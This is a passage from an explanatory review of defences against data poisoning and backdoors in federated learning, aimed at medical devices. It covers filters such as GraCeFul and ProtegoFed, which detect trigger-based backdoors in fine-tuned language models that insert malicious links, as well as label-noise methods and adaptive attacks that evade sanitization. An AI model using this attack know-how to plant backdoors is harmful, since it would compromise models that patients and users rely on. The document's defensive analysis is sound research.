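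On the German signs, with evenly distributed data and one trigger, plain FedAvg had an attack success rate of over 90%. FL-PBM reduced it to about 5%, which Wehbi and colleagues consider normal misclassification, and had a clean accuracy above 93%. After 100 rounds, RDFL, a server-side screening method, had a clean accuracy of about 94%, but about 20% of the attacks still succeeded.

| Signs and data | Triggers | Clean accuracy with FL-PBM | Attack success rate with FL-PBM |
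|---|---|---|---|
| German, even | One | Above 93% | About 5% |
| German, even | Several | Above 93% | Below 5% |
| Belgian, even | One | Above 97% (round 100) | About 0% |
| Belgian, even | Several | Above 96% | About 0% |
| German, non-IID | One | About 90% | About 0% |
| German, non-IID | Several | Above 86% | About 0% |
| Belgian, non-IID | One | 89% | 0% |
| Belgian, non-IID | Several | About 86% | About 0% |

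The Belgian results are encouraging for small devices because each client had only 30 images per class in the tests with evenly distributed data. With non-IID data, protection sometimes took longer to develop. On the German signs with several triggers, the attack success rate fell from just under 25% in the early rounds to just under 15% after 100 rounds.

Spectral signatures had failed on raw pixels, but FL-PBM succeeded, probably because the attack it faced was much easier to see. Traffic signs of one type resemble one another more than photographs of birds do, the triangle was bigger than most of the triggers on CIFAR-10, and the affected clients held far more poison. A client with 150 images per class and 70% of one class poisoned would have 105 triangles among 255 images in the target class, or 41%.

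That is close to the point where the method would backfire. In the non-IID tests on German signs, classes ranged from 100 to 200 images. If an attacker poisoned 70% of a class of 200 and moved the images to a class of 100, the 140 poisoned images would outnumber the genuine ones, and the client would delete the genuine images and keep the poisoned ones. The low success rates suggest that this was rare or did little harm, but Wehbi and colleagues don't separate the results by the share of images poisoned. They also don't report how many poisoned images the filter found or how many genuine ones it deleted.

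Wehbi and colleagues assume trusted hardware that prevents an attacker from altering the filter. The clients they call malicious still ran it, so the tests apply to malicious data providers.

### Filters that use gradients

A record's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that describes how training on the record would change the model. It depends on both the measurement and the label, so it can reveal a false label as well as a trigger.

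Yang and colleagues built a gradient filter for the subtle poison that filtering by loss had missed. They found that only some poisoned photographs were harmful. Out of 500, about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the model was trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when only the last layer of an existing model was trained. The harmful photographs had gradients that differed from those of the rest of their class and from one another. Throughout training, the filter repeatedly picks representative records in each class, assigns every other record to the most similar representative, and drops any representative with no other records assigned to it.

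Yang and colleagues remove isolated records, whereas FL-PBM removes a compact group. Records that share a trigger tend to form a group, so Yang and colleagues' method could miss them. FL-PBM could miss scattered poisoned records.

Some methods use gradients without trying to identify individual records. In *FIDELIS* (2025), each client trains a poison detector on 45 statistics that summarise the gradients of whole batches. This takes less computation, but most of the records in a suspicious batch may still be genuine.

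*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a filter that works with single records. It converts each record's gradient into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which separates smooth patterns from rapidly changing ones. For example, the transform turns (3, 3, 3, 3) into (6, 0, 0, 0), where only the lowest frequency is present, and (3, −3, 3, −3) into about (0, 2.3, 0, 5.5), where the highest frequency is strongest.

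GraCeFul is based on the idea that a backdoor is a very simple rule. Any question with the trigger gets the same malicious addition to its answer, whereas ordinary questions need different answers. Earlier research found that networks learn such simple rules faster and mainly through low frequencies. GraCeFul therefore keeps the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies, reduces them to 32 numbers with PCA, divides the records into two clusters and removes the smaller one.

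Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on two language models and four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the training records poisoned. The attacks added trigger words or a trigger sentence to the questions, and a malicious link to the answers. On Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul found 87% to 89% of the poisoned records in WebQA and at least 98% in the other three datasets. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 12 tests.

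CUBE, the method used for comparison, clusters the model's internal features much as activation clustering does. It found every poisoned record but also removed a great many genuine ones. The published scores imply that in its worst test it removed about 69% of the training data, although only 10% was poisoned.

GraCeFul worked with gradients from the last layers, but with gradients from the first layer the attack still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time. GraCeFul detects the mark left by the poison, which is clearest near the output. Chen and colleagues' filter instead uses early layers because poison barely affects them.

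### What happens when the records are split up

GraCeFul was originally tested with all the records in one place. *ProtegoFed* reports a test in which ten clients each ran GraCeFul on their own share of WebQA, again with 10% of the records poisoned. The table compares the result with the original one for the same attack on a Llama model. The figures for genuine records are calculated from the published scores.

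| | All records together | Split over ten clients |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records found | 87.35% | 48.82% |
| Genuine records removed | About 0% | About 35% |
| Attack success rate after filtering | 0% | 86.27% |

After the split, the filter did little better than chance. It removed about 36% of all records, and removing that many at random would have caught about 36% of the poisoned ones.

One client recognised none of its poisoned records, while another flagged many genuine ones. With only a few poisoned records on each client, the clusters were less distinct, and a client could not tell that it had divided its records wrongly.

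Results varied with the model and the data. On another model, Vicuna, the ten clients found 66% of the poison from the same attack and 79% from a second one. On the FreebaseQA dataset, clients that filtered separately found all the poison, even when the records were split among 25 clients. CUBE was affected most, finding no poisoned records in the tests with 25 clients and evenly distributed data, probably in part because each client first has to train an extra model on its own few records.

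### How ProtegoFed shares a reference point

ProtegoFed gives the clients a shared picture of what genuine records look like. It was built for organisations that jointly adapt a language model, and it runs once, before the first training round.

1. Each client calculates a gradient for each of its records. It uses only one small part of the last layer, with 16,384 parameters, and converts the gradient into frequencies.
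2. It compresses the result to two dimensions and clusters the records with two different algorithms, keeping the division with the better silhouette score. If both scores are low (one below 0.2 and the other below 0.4), it treats all its records as genuine for now.
3. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster.
4. The server clusters the centres from all the clients, averages those in the largest group and sends the resulting global centre back.
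5. Each client adds the global centre to its records, clusters them again and keeps only the records that end up in the same cluster as the global centre.

In an invented example, each record is a single number, and genuine records lie near 2 and poisoned ones near 8. Four clients with few poisoned records send centres of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. A fifth has 30 genuine records and 70 poisoned ones, so it sends 8.0. The server groups the first four centres and returns their average, 2.05. When the fifth client clusters its records again, 2.05 falls among the 30 genuine ones, so the client keeps those and discards the 70 poisoned ones. Without the server's average, it would have kept the poisoned records and discarded the genuine ones.

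The main tests used the same four datasets as GraCeFul, spread evenly over 25 clients. For three of the datasets, each client had 200 records, about 20 of them poisoned. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned records, and the attack success rate was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The lowest detection rate, 92%, was on WebQA, although the paper's text gives 99.08% for what appears to be the same test. In the result with the lower figure, the filter also removed about 3% of the genuine records.

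The global centre helped most when poisoned records were unevenly spread across clients. In the hardest setting, where they could make up most of a client's data, clients found about half of them without the global centre and nearly all of them with it. In a further test, 40% of clients had 10% of their records poisoned, and the other 60% had 70% poisoned by two separate attackers using different triggers. Adding the global centre raised the share of poisoned records found from 11% to 99%.

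ProtegoFed worked in this last test because the mostly clean clients still formed the largest group, 40% against 30% and 30%. If a single attacker had poisoned the other 60%, the global centre would probably have represented the poisoned data, and even the clean clients would have used it as their reference. ProtegoFed failed when most of the data on every client was poisoned.

The filter sometimes removed a lot of genuine data too. Nearly half of the records it removed were genuine on one dataset in the hardest setting, and also in a test on the smallest language model, which had one billion parameters. When there was no poison, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

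### When every client holds some poison

Update screening assumes that some clients are clean. *ProtegoFed* reports that when every client had the same share of poisoned records, the backdoor began to appear at a share of about 2% and was pronounced at about 10%. When only some clients were affected, each with 10% of its records poisoned, the attack's success rose quickly with the number of affected clients.

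Krum hardly helped when 10% of every client's records were poisoned. It left the attack success rate above 90% in 12 of the 16 tests. On WebQA, the attack that added trigger words succeeded 98.08% of the time with no defence and 96.75% with Krum. Krum picks the most typical update, which is useful if a few bad ones differ from the rest. Here, every client had learned the same backdoor from its own records, so there was no clean update to pick. Filtering avoids this problem because it separates the poisoned records from the rest of each client's data.

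Filtering alone, by contrast, does not stop malicious clients, which can skip it. In another experiment, such clients skipped the filter and sent the server misleading centres. When 40% of clients were malicious, the honest ones still found 99.49% of their poisoned records, but the malicious clients' updates gave the backdoor a 40.29% success rate. Adding a method that screens updates reduced that rate to zero.

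### How the methods compare

| Method | Signal used | What leaves the device | Main assumptions | Data tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues | Spread of a network's late features | All records, as the method is centralised | A network trained on the poison; an upper limit on its amount | Small photographs | At most 7 of 500 poisoned images left |
| FL-PBM, Wehbi and colleagues | Position of raw images after PCA | Only the usual update | Trusted hardware; poison is the smaller group in its class | Traffic signs | Attack success rate of about 0–5% |
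| GraCeFul, Wu and colleagues | Low frequencies of each record's gradient | All records, as the method is centralised | Poison is the smaller group; enough records to compare | Question answering | Attack success rate of 0%, but 86.27% in one test over ten clients |
| ProtegoFed, *ProtegoFed* | Frequencies of each record's gradient, with a global centre | The centre of the client's largest cluster, then the usual update | Honest clients and server; mostly clean clients form the largest group | Question answering | 92–100% of poison found; attack success rate of 0% |

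The centre that a ProtegoFed client sends is not anonymous, even though it isn't a patient's record. The cosine transform is reversible, so the server can turn the centre back into an average gradient for the records in the cluster, which is the same kind of information as an ordinary update. Secure aggregation could hide individual updates, but it couldn't hide the centres, because the server needs to see each one separately to group them.

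FL-PBM was tested only on traffic signs, and ProtegoFed only on language models. It is unclear whether anyone tested a comparable federated filter on ECGs or other medical signals in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have studied poisoning in wearables, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 label-flipping attack on activity recognition, but this work does not show how either filter would perform.

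The results may not carry over directly. The triangle was always in a corner of the image, so it affected the same few pixels each time. A notch in an ECG might fall at a slightly different point in each beat, and PCA on the raw trace would then spread it over many directions.

ProtegoFed relies on backdoors being simpler than the model's ordinary task, which is plausible when every question needs its own answer. But an arrhythmia classifier already gives thousands of different beats the same label, much as a backdoor maps many inputs to one output, so the difference in frequencies might be smaller. ProtegoFed's clients also began with a capable language model, whereas a new arrhythmia classifier starts from random parameters, and its first gradients may be little help in identifying false beats.

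The global centre may also be harder to use with heart monitors. The clients in ProtegoFed's tests had genuine records from the same dataset and differed mainly in how much poison they held. With heart monitors, the genuine records differ from wearer to wearer, so a centre calculated from most wearers' records could lie far from every normal beat of a wearer with an unusual heart.

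## Telling poison from faulty sensors, labelling errors and rare patients

Filters flag records that differ from the rest. In medicine, many unpoisoned records also differ, because an electrode slipped, a doctor made a debatable diagnosis or the patient's heart is unlike most people's. A filter that can't distinguish these records from poisoned ones may remove more good data than bad.

### Honest records that look wrong

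A loose electrode can flatten an ECG trace or add sudden jumps to it. Movement is harder to recognise because it can be rhythmic. For example, a patient brushing their teeth while wearing a monitor can produce a trace that resembles a dangerously fast heartbeat. Traces distorted in either way don't show what the heart was doing, so removing them usually does no harm. Treating them as attacks would be a mistake, though, because a hospital that investigated every loose electrode would soon start to ignore the warnings.

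Labels can look wrong because doctors disagree about them. *FedGSCA* (Ye, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) used colon tissue images labelled by three pathologists, who disagreed about roughly 40% of the training images. A filter that removes records with unexpected labels will tend to remove such borderline cases, which may be the ones doctors most need help with.

A whole hospital can also look faulty because its patients are unusual. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares a cancer hospital with a general hospital. If most scans in the federation are healthy, the shared model makes larger errors on scans of cancer, so the cancer hospital has a high average error, as it would with bad labels. Update screening has the same problem, and *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a server that excludes "low-quality" updates along with malicious ones.

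### Why most of what a filter removes may be genuine

Suppose a federation holds 10,000 records, of which 100 are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Poisoned | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Kept | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 removed records, or about 16%, are poison. The filter is fairly accurate, but there are 99 times as many genuine records as poisoned ones, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If *p* is the poisoned share of the data, *t* the share of poison that the filter catches and *f* the share of genuine records that it wrongly flags, then the poisoned share of what it removes is

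*t*·*p* / (*t*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

With the same filter, 68% of the removed records would be poison if a tenth of all records were poisoned, but only 2% if one in a thousand were. If nobody had attacked the federation, the filter would still remove 500 genuine records. For at least half of the removed records to be poison in the original example, the filter would have to flag less than 1% of genuine records.

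A filter can remove far more genuine records than poisoned ones. *ProtegoFed* tested GraCeFul on ten separate clients, and the published scores imply that only about 14% of the removed records were poisoned. The clients lost about a third of their genuine records, yet clean accuracy fell only from 42.67% to 41.14%. A small fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a filter has removed little of value.

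Now suppose that 50 of the genuine records come from patients with a rare condition, and that the filter flags 40% of them. The model loses 20 of its 50 examples of the condition. If the filter still removes 495 genuine records in all, the other 475 come from the remaining 9,850, a rate of 4.8%. The overall rate of 5% hides the much higher rate for the rare condition, as would clean accuracy if the condition were equally rare in the test data.

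Some hospitals could lose a larger share of these patients' records than others. If 25 hospitals have two of these patients each, and the filter flags each record independently with probability 0.4, about four hospitals (25 × 0.4²) would lose both records.

### Checking whether a reading is plausible

One way to recognise a faulty reading is to check whether a body could produce it. A skin thermometer whose reading drops by ten degrees in a minute has probably come off. This check works well for quantities that change slowly, but less well for heart rate, because some arrhythmias can take the heart from 70 to 180 beats a minute almost at once. A strict limit on the rate of change would remove the onset of the arrhythmia, which is what the monitor is meant to detect.

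Comparing two sensors can help identify faulty readings. Many wearables record an ECG and also measure the pulse with a light sensor. If the ECG shows 180 beats a minute while the light sensor shows a steady 72, the ECG may be picking up movement, and the wearable's motion sensor can help confirm this. But the sensors can also disagree because the patient is ill. In atrial fibrillation, some heartbeats are too weak to produce a pulse at the wrist, so the ECG correctly counts more beats than the light sensor. A filter that removed every disagreement would remove valid data from some of these patients.

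Fixed limits have a similar weakness. *Dis-AE* (2023), a study of blood counts from blood donors, kept only people between 1 and 2.2 metres tall who weighed between 45 and 200 kilograms and had a body mass index below 60. These limits are reasonable for adult donors, but a hospital that applied them to all its patients would exclude nearly all young children. It would also exclude an adult 1.5 metres tall who weighs 44 kilograms, with a healthy body mass index of 19.6.

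The limits have to suit the site. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal for a newborn but alarming for an adult, so a maternity ward and a heart clinic need different limits. None of these checks detects label flipping.

### Separating bad labels from unusual patients

Researchers call wrong or debatable labels "noisy", whatever the cause, and have developed methods for training on them. Many of these methods use the loss, which can help distinguish honest disagreement from an attack. On a borderline image, the model might give the supplied label a probability of 45%, for a loss of 0.80. If an attacker relabels an obvious case, the probability might be 2%, for a loss of 3.91. But a correct label on a rare condition the model has hardly seen might have a probability of 3% and a loss of 3.51, so loss alone can't reliably separate rare patients from attacks.

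Wu and colleagues' method, FedNoRo, deals with part of this problem by comparing hospitals one class at a time to find those with noisy labels.

1. The clients train a shared model for a few rounds with FedAvg, adjusting for how common each class is in their own data.
2. Each client calculates the model's average loss for each class separately and sends these averages to the server.
3. The server rescales the averages for each class so that the lowest client scores 0 and the highest scores 1.
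4. It fits a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to the clients' scores and treats the group with the higher losses as noisy.

In this invented example, the model finds cancer harder to recognise than healthy tissue.

| Hospital | Healthy share of scans | Loss on healthy scans | Loss on cancer scans | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, good labels | 90% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Cancer, good labels | 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
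| General, many bad labels | 90% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.77 |

The cancer hospital has the highest average loss of the three hospitals. Comparing loss within each class shows that it matches the general hospital with good labels, and that the hospital with bad labels is the outlier.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 67,969 brain CT images, divided among 20 clients. In one test, six clients had wrong labels on 30% to 50% of their images. FedCorr, an earlier method, compares clients by a single number that measures how complex the patterns around their records are. Selecting clients by this number caught all six noisy ones but also flagged five of the 14 clean ones, a precision of 54.5%. FedNoRo found 99.7% of the noisy clients on average, with a precision of 98.8%.

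The next table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the brain images and for 25,331 images of skin disease. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

| Images and noise | FedAvg | FedCorr | FedAvg with class balancing | FedNoRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 40% of clients noisy | 60.52 | 53.62 | 66.60 | 70.69 |
| Skin, 40% of clients noisy | 61.83 | 42.54 | 66.34 | 68.59 |
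| Skin, 60% of clients noisy | 54.35 | 38.40 | 61.20 | 66.00 |

FedCorr did worse than no defence, probably because it assumes that all classes are about equally common. Much of FedNoRo's advantage over FedAvg came from class balancing, which doesn't detect bad labels. These comparisons use each method's best score from any round, and a hospital couldn't identify the best round without clean test data. Over the last ten rounds of the hardest skin test, FedNoRo averaged 60.65% and FedAvg 49.88%.

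FedNoRo keeps the clients it suspects but gives them less weight. Their weight depends on how far their models are from the nearest clean client's model, and the most distant client keeps about 37% of its usual weight. Suspected clients also learn partly from the shared model's predictions instead of their own labels. On the brain images, keeping the suspected clients gave a balanced accuracy of 70.69%, compared with 69.67% for dropping them. This small gain depends on the suspected clients being careless, not hostile, because a suspected attacker would also keep at least about 37% of its usual weight.

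### Results with real disagreement

Wu and colleagues used neural networks to generate wrong labels, mostly for difficult images. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) used six datasets with real label errors. In five, the errors came from disagreement between people, and in the sixth from automatic labelling. The task was to outline structures such as tumours, with three to five clients per dataset.

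The results use the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one and is 100 for a perfect match. The table gives simple averages of the published scores across the six datasets. FedSelect chooses which records and clients to learn from, and IOP-FL adapts the shared model to each client.

| Method | All labels clean | Half of each client's labels noisy | Some clients entirely noisy | All labels noisy |
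|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedCorr | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| IOP-FL | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| FedSelect | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |

Honest disagreement over labels did surprisingly little damage when it was spread evenly across clients. FedAvg lost only one point when half of each client's images had noisy labels. FedSelect ranked best overall, but it beat FedAvg by an average of only 1.0 to 1.5 points, and Bujotzek and colleagues found that few of the improvements on FedAvg were statistically significant.

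FedCorr, which replaces labels it classifies as wrong, lost almost four points when every label was clean. On photographs of the retina, it scored 82.2, against 93.2 for FedAvg. Replacing good labels may not explain all of the loss, but the result suggests that a defence can lower performance when there is nothing to defend against. FedCorr was the best method on prostate tissue, where the experts disagreed most.

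Ye and colleagues report more favourable results for FedCorr on the colon images that divided the three pathologists. The F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes) was 69.33 for FedAvg, 75.10 for FedCorr, 75.27 for FedNoRo and 76.92 for their own method. The ranking changes from one dataset to another, so a hospital would need to test these methods on its own kind of data. None of the three studies tested them against backdoors.

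### Different thresholds for different sites and classes

Ye and colleagues' method, FedGSCA, sets a separate threshold for each client. The clients pool information about what the losses of clean and noisy records look like, and each client uses it to estimate the probability that a record is clean. The record passes if this probability is at least

*τ* = min(0.5·(1 + *σ*/*μ*), 0.8)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on that client's records. The idea is that widely scattered losses are a sign of bad labels, so a client with scattered losses should face a stricter test.

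Rare patients can scatter the losses too, so the formula can set a stricter threshold for a hospital with better labels. Suppose a hospital has only correct labels, with a loss of 0.1 on 95% of its records and 3.0 on the 5% that come from rare patients. The mean is 0.245 and the standard deviation about 0.63, so the hospital gets the strictest threshold, 0.8. A hospital with mediocre labels throughout, whose losses are around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, gets a looser threshold of 0.6.

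FedGSCA keeps the records that fail. If they make up at least 10% of the client's data, it discards their labels and uses the shared model to assign new ones. The model's confidence in a new label must reach a threshold, which is lower for classes on which it is usually less confident. If its average confidence is 0.95 for normal beats and 0.57 for a rare arrhythmia, the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.48. With a fixed threshold of 0.80, the model would hardly ever label a beat as the arrhythmia.

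Relabelling a beat can do more harm than deleting it. If the filter wrongly flags a genuine rare beat and the model classifies it as normal with 85% confidence, the beat goes back into training with a false label. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk with a training method that allows for more than one plausible label.

The 10% rule also limits the method as a defence against poison. If less than 10% of a client's records fail, the client trains on all its records with their original labels. The filter in the base-rate example flagged 5.9% of records, so a client with that share flagged would keep all the poison.

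The evidence that lower thresholds help with rare diseases is weak. Removing the class-specific thresholds lowered the F1 score on the colon images by only 0.68 points. The rarest of the four classes still made up about a sixth of the training images, so the test provides little evidence about a condition that affects one patient in 200.

### What filtering does to rare classes

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven medical image datasets. All the data were in one place, but the study usefully compares balanced and unbalanced classes. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the last stages of training. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks the records with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. Its variant Co-teaching+ concentrates on records where the networks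 disagree. DivideMix splits the records by loss and ignores the labels of the suspect group.

| Images and share of wrong labels | No filtering | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, fairly balanced, 20% | 86.00 | 90.49 | 92.30 | 90.33 |
| Bowel tissue, fairly balanced, 50% | 56.54 | 86.54 | 66.09 | 82.35 |
| Skin, unbalanced, 20% | 79.97 | 73.08 | 66.88 | 66.72 |
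| Skin, unbalanced, 50% | 55.43 | 65.65 | 61.17 | 66.86 |

On the balanced bowel images, filtering helped at both noise levels. On the skin images with 20% of labels wrong, it reduced accuracy by 7 to 13 points. About two thirds of the images in that skin collection show ordinary moles, so a model that called everything a mole would score about 67%. Two of the filtered models scored almost exactly that, so they may have nearly stopped recognising the rarer diseases, though overall accuracy can't confirm this. However, Co-teaching helped on two other unbalanced datasets, of blood cells and abdominal organs.

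On datasets with real label errors, the two best methods on average keep every record and limit how closely the model can fit wrong labels. Ma and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to treat suspect records more gently when poison isn't the main concern.

Deleting individual readings can also affect patients unequally. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of filtering in intensive-care records, notes that changing a few of a patient's many heart-rate readings makes little difference, but the same patient may have only one or two results for a particular blood test during a stay, and losing one could matter a great deal. The study provides a tool that shows which records and patients each step of a filter removes. This is useful because small groups often disappear from data even without an attack or a filter for poison. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that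 researchers commonly drop minority groups during data processing or merge them into a single "other" group, often for convenience.

None of these studies ran a poison filter on a network of medical devices and counted the rare patients it removed. The 40% in the example above is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. Developers could measure it by reporting how many genuine records their filter removes from each class and each site, as well as in total.

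### Quarantine and review

A client can quarantine a suspect record instead of deleting it, keeping it in storage but out of training until a person has reviewed it or a better model has retested it. If the record turns out to be genuine, the client has only delayed using it.

In the base-rate example, quarantine would leave clinicians with 590 records to review, which is about 20 hours of work at two minutes each. If the reviewers judge 90% of both poisoned and genuine records correctly, they release about 445 of the 495 genuine records and confirm about 85 of the 95 poisoned ones. Poison then makes up 63% of what the federation discards, instead of 16%, but about ten poisoned records return to training and join the five that the filter missed. If the reviewers are equally accurate on the rare condition, 18 of its 20 quarantined records also return to training.

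Reviewers may well be less accurate on rare conditions, and the disagreement over the colon images shows that one reviewer isn't always enough. A hospital with limited time could send the rare classes to two reviewers first. In the example, this means only 20 genuine records, plus any poisoned ones with the same label. To keep the records private, the review should take place at the hospital that already holds them.

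Reviewers can also look for patterns across records. Honest labelling errors should mostly involve conditions that doctors confuse, and a sensor fault should affect a continuous stretch of recordings from one device. If the same account labelled 80 clear arrhythmias "normal", an attack or a software fault is much more likely than 80 separate misjudgements.

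## Poison designed to look normal

Most of the attackers in the tests so far did not try to get past the filter. A real attacker might know the filter exists and shape the false records to pass it. Researchers call this adaptive poisoning. A filter may offer little protection against it even if it catches every attacker who does not try to evade detection.

### Five filters and an informed attacker

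Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five common filters. Each filter scores records by a different sign that something is wrong:

- distance from the average record of the same class;
- distance from that average along the line between the two class averages;
- the model's loss on the record;
- how badly the data's main directions of variation describe the record;
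- distance to the record's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker could add false records equal to 3% of the genuine ones. The defender's filter then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more records in total than the attacker had added. The attacker knew the genuine training data, the test data and the training method, but not which of five filters the defender would use. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it greatly increased the model's errors whichever filter the defender used.

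The table shows the error rates for the strongest attack on each dataset, against whichever filter worked best.

| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 12% | 29% |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits, only ones and sevens | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

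On the Enron data, 3% was only about 124 false emails. Older attacks did much less damage because they were not designed to evade the filters. The usual method at the time, which adjusts each false record separately, never raised the Enron error above 10%. An earlier attack by the same three researchers also raised it to only 10%, because the loss filter caught much of the poison. Koh and colleagues warn that a defence tested only on basic attacks may give "a false sense of security".

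The fastest of the new attacks also needed little computing power. It took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach an error of 17% on the Enron data.

### Why the poison gets through

A filter keeps every record inside some accepted region, and false records can do harm without leaving it.

In this invented example, a monitor stores 900 normal beats with an average spike width of 90 milliseconds and 100 arrhythmias with an average of 160. A simple classifier puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 125. The filter keeps a beat labelled as an arrhythmia if its width is within 45 milliseconds of the arrhythmia average, so it accepts widths from 115 to 205.

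Now 30 false arrhythmias, each 120 milliseconds wide, enter the data and all pass the filter. They lower the arrhythmia average to about 151 milliseconds, which moves the boundary to about 120, so normal beats between 120 and 125 milliseconds wide raise false alarms. Each false beat moves the boundary by only about 0.15 milliseconds, but all 30 move it in the same direction. Accidental errors are more likely to move it in different directions and partly cancel out.

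The accepted range has also shifted, because the filter calculates the average from data that include the false beats. It now accepts widths from about 106 to 196 milliseconds, so it lets in false records it would have rejected before.

A filter that measures the distance to a record's neighbours would flag a single beat in an empty part of the data. But if 30 false beats lie close together, each has 29 near neighbours and none looks isolated. Grouping also helps the attacker against some of the other filters. Fitting a group reduces the model's total loss more than fitting a single odd record, so the loss on the false records falls, and the data's main directions of variation may shift to include the group.

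Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can place all the false records at just two points, one for each class, and still produce any model that the same number of scattered records could. This holds for two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression. The proof assumes that the accepted region stays fixed and is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Removing exact duplicates is a weak defence, because the false records only have to be close together.

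Unlike the five filters, the mixture model in FL-PBM looks for compact groups, so it might find a tight group of false records more easily. But it deletes a group only if that group is very well separated from the rest of its class, so poison close to the genuine records could still get through.

A person might notice false records that pass every automatic check. The false emails did not have to contain grammatical sentences, so a reader might have spotted them, and a cardiologist might reject a false heartbeat. Quarantine wouldn't help much with such records, because reviewers see only those that the filter has flagged.

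### How far the results apply

One objection to Koh and colleagues' attack is that it assumes the attacker knows too much. They reply that a defence should hold even against an attacker who knows how it works, and *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that determined attackers can often work out a system's details.

Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about how the defender trained the model. The attacks generally still worked when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function, except against the loss filter, which prevented much of the damage. This filter relies on the trained model, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly is also likely to misjudge which records will pass. The tests didn't cover an attacker who had never seen the training data, which would usually be the case in a federation.

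A second objection is that the worst results came from text classifiers trained centrally. The damage varied greatly between datasets and was slight on the ones and sevens. Koh and colleagues suggest that data are easier to attack when each record has many features and the classes are hard to separate, but they leave the question open. Some arrhythmias look very different from normal beats and others only slightly, so the risk could vary by diagnosis.

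The models were also linear, but many medical classifiers are neural networks. The attacks were designed on the assumption that training finds the best possible parameters. This is not guaranteed for a neural network, and Koh and colleagues don't know whether the attacks would still work on one. But neural networks are vulnerable to other disguised poison, since spectral signatures failed against hidden triggers.

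The experiments measured only attacks that increase overall error. Koh and colleagues note that targeted attacks, such as backdoors, need less control over the training data.

### Limiting the worst possible damage

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, published in 2017, the same three researchers instead calculated a limit on the damage from any attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The limit is

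*L* ≤ *C*(*θ*) + *ε*·*W*(*θ*)

where *L* is the poisoned model's average loss on the genuine training records and *ε* is the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. The symbol *θ* stands for any model the defender cares to choose for the calculation. *C*(*θ*) is that model's average loss on the genuine records, and *W*(*θ*) is its largest loss on any record the filter would accept.

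The argument has three steps.

1. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the genuine and false records together, so its total can't be higher than that of *θ*.
2. Every false record has to pass the filter, so it adds at most *W*(*θ*) to the total for *θ*.
3. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the genuine records alone can't be higher than its total.

The defender then looks for the *θ* that gives the lowest limit. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on the genuine records and a loss of at most 1.5 on anything the filter accepts. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. The loss that support vector machines normally use is at least 1 for every misclassified record, so the poisoned model misclassifies at most 9.5% of the genuine records. If the filter accepted records with a loss of 12, the limit would be 0.41, which is too high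 to be useful.

The researchers first applied this to an ideal filter that knew the true class averages. Even with 30% poison, they could certify an error of at most 7% on the ones and sevens and 10% on the photographs of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried caused an error above 4%. On the film reviews, an attack with 3% poison still raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same type of filter.

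A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, an attack could move the filter and raise the error on the ones and sevens from 1% to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the researchers could still certify that both image datasets were resilient.

The limit depends on several conditions:

- The model's loss on the training data has to be close to its loss on new data, which requires enough records.
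- The filter must not remove genuine records that matter much to the model.
- The loss must be convex in the model's parameters, so that training can't get stuck in a poor solution. This excludes ordinary neural networks.
- The attacker can add records but not alter existing ones.

These conditions are hard to meet on a heart monitor. A few hundred beats may not be enough data, a filter may remove the only examples of a rare arrhythmia, and the classifier is often a neural network. An attacker who flips labels also alters existing records. Even if all the conditions were met, the limit would apply to average loss, so it would not rule out a backdoor or a serious failure on one rare heart condition.

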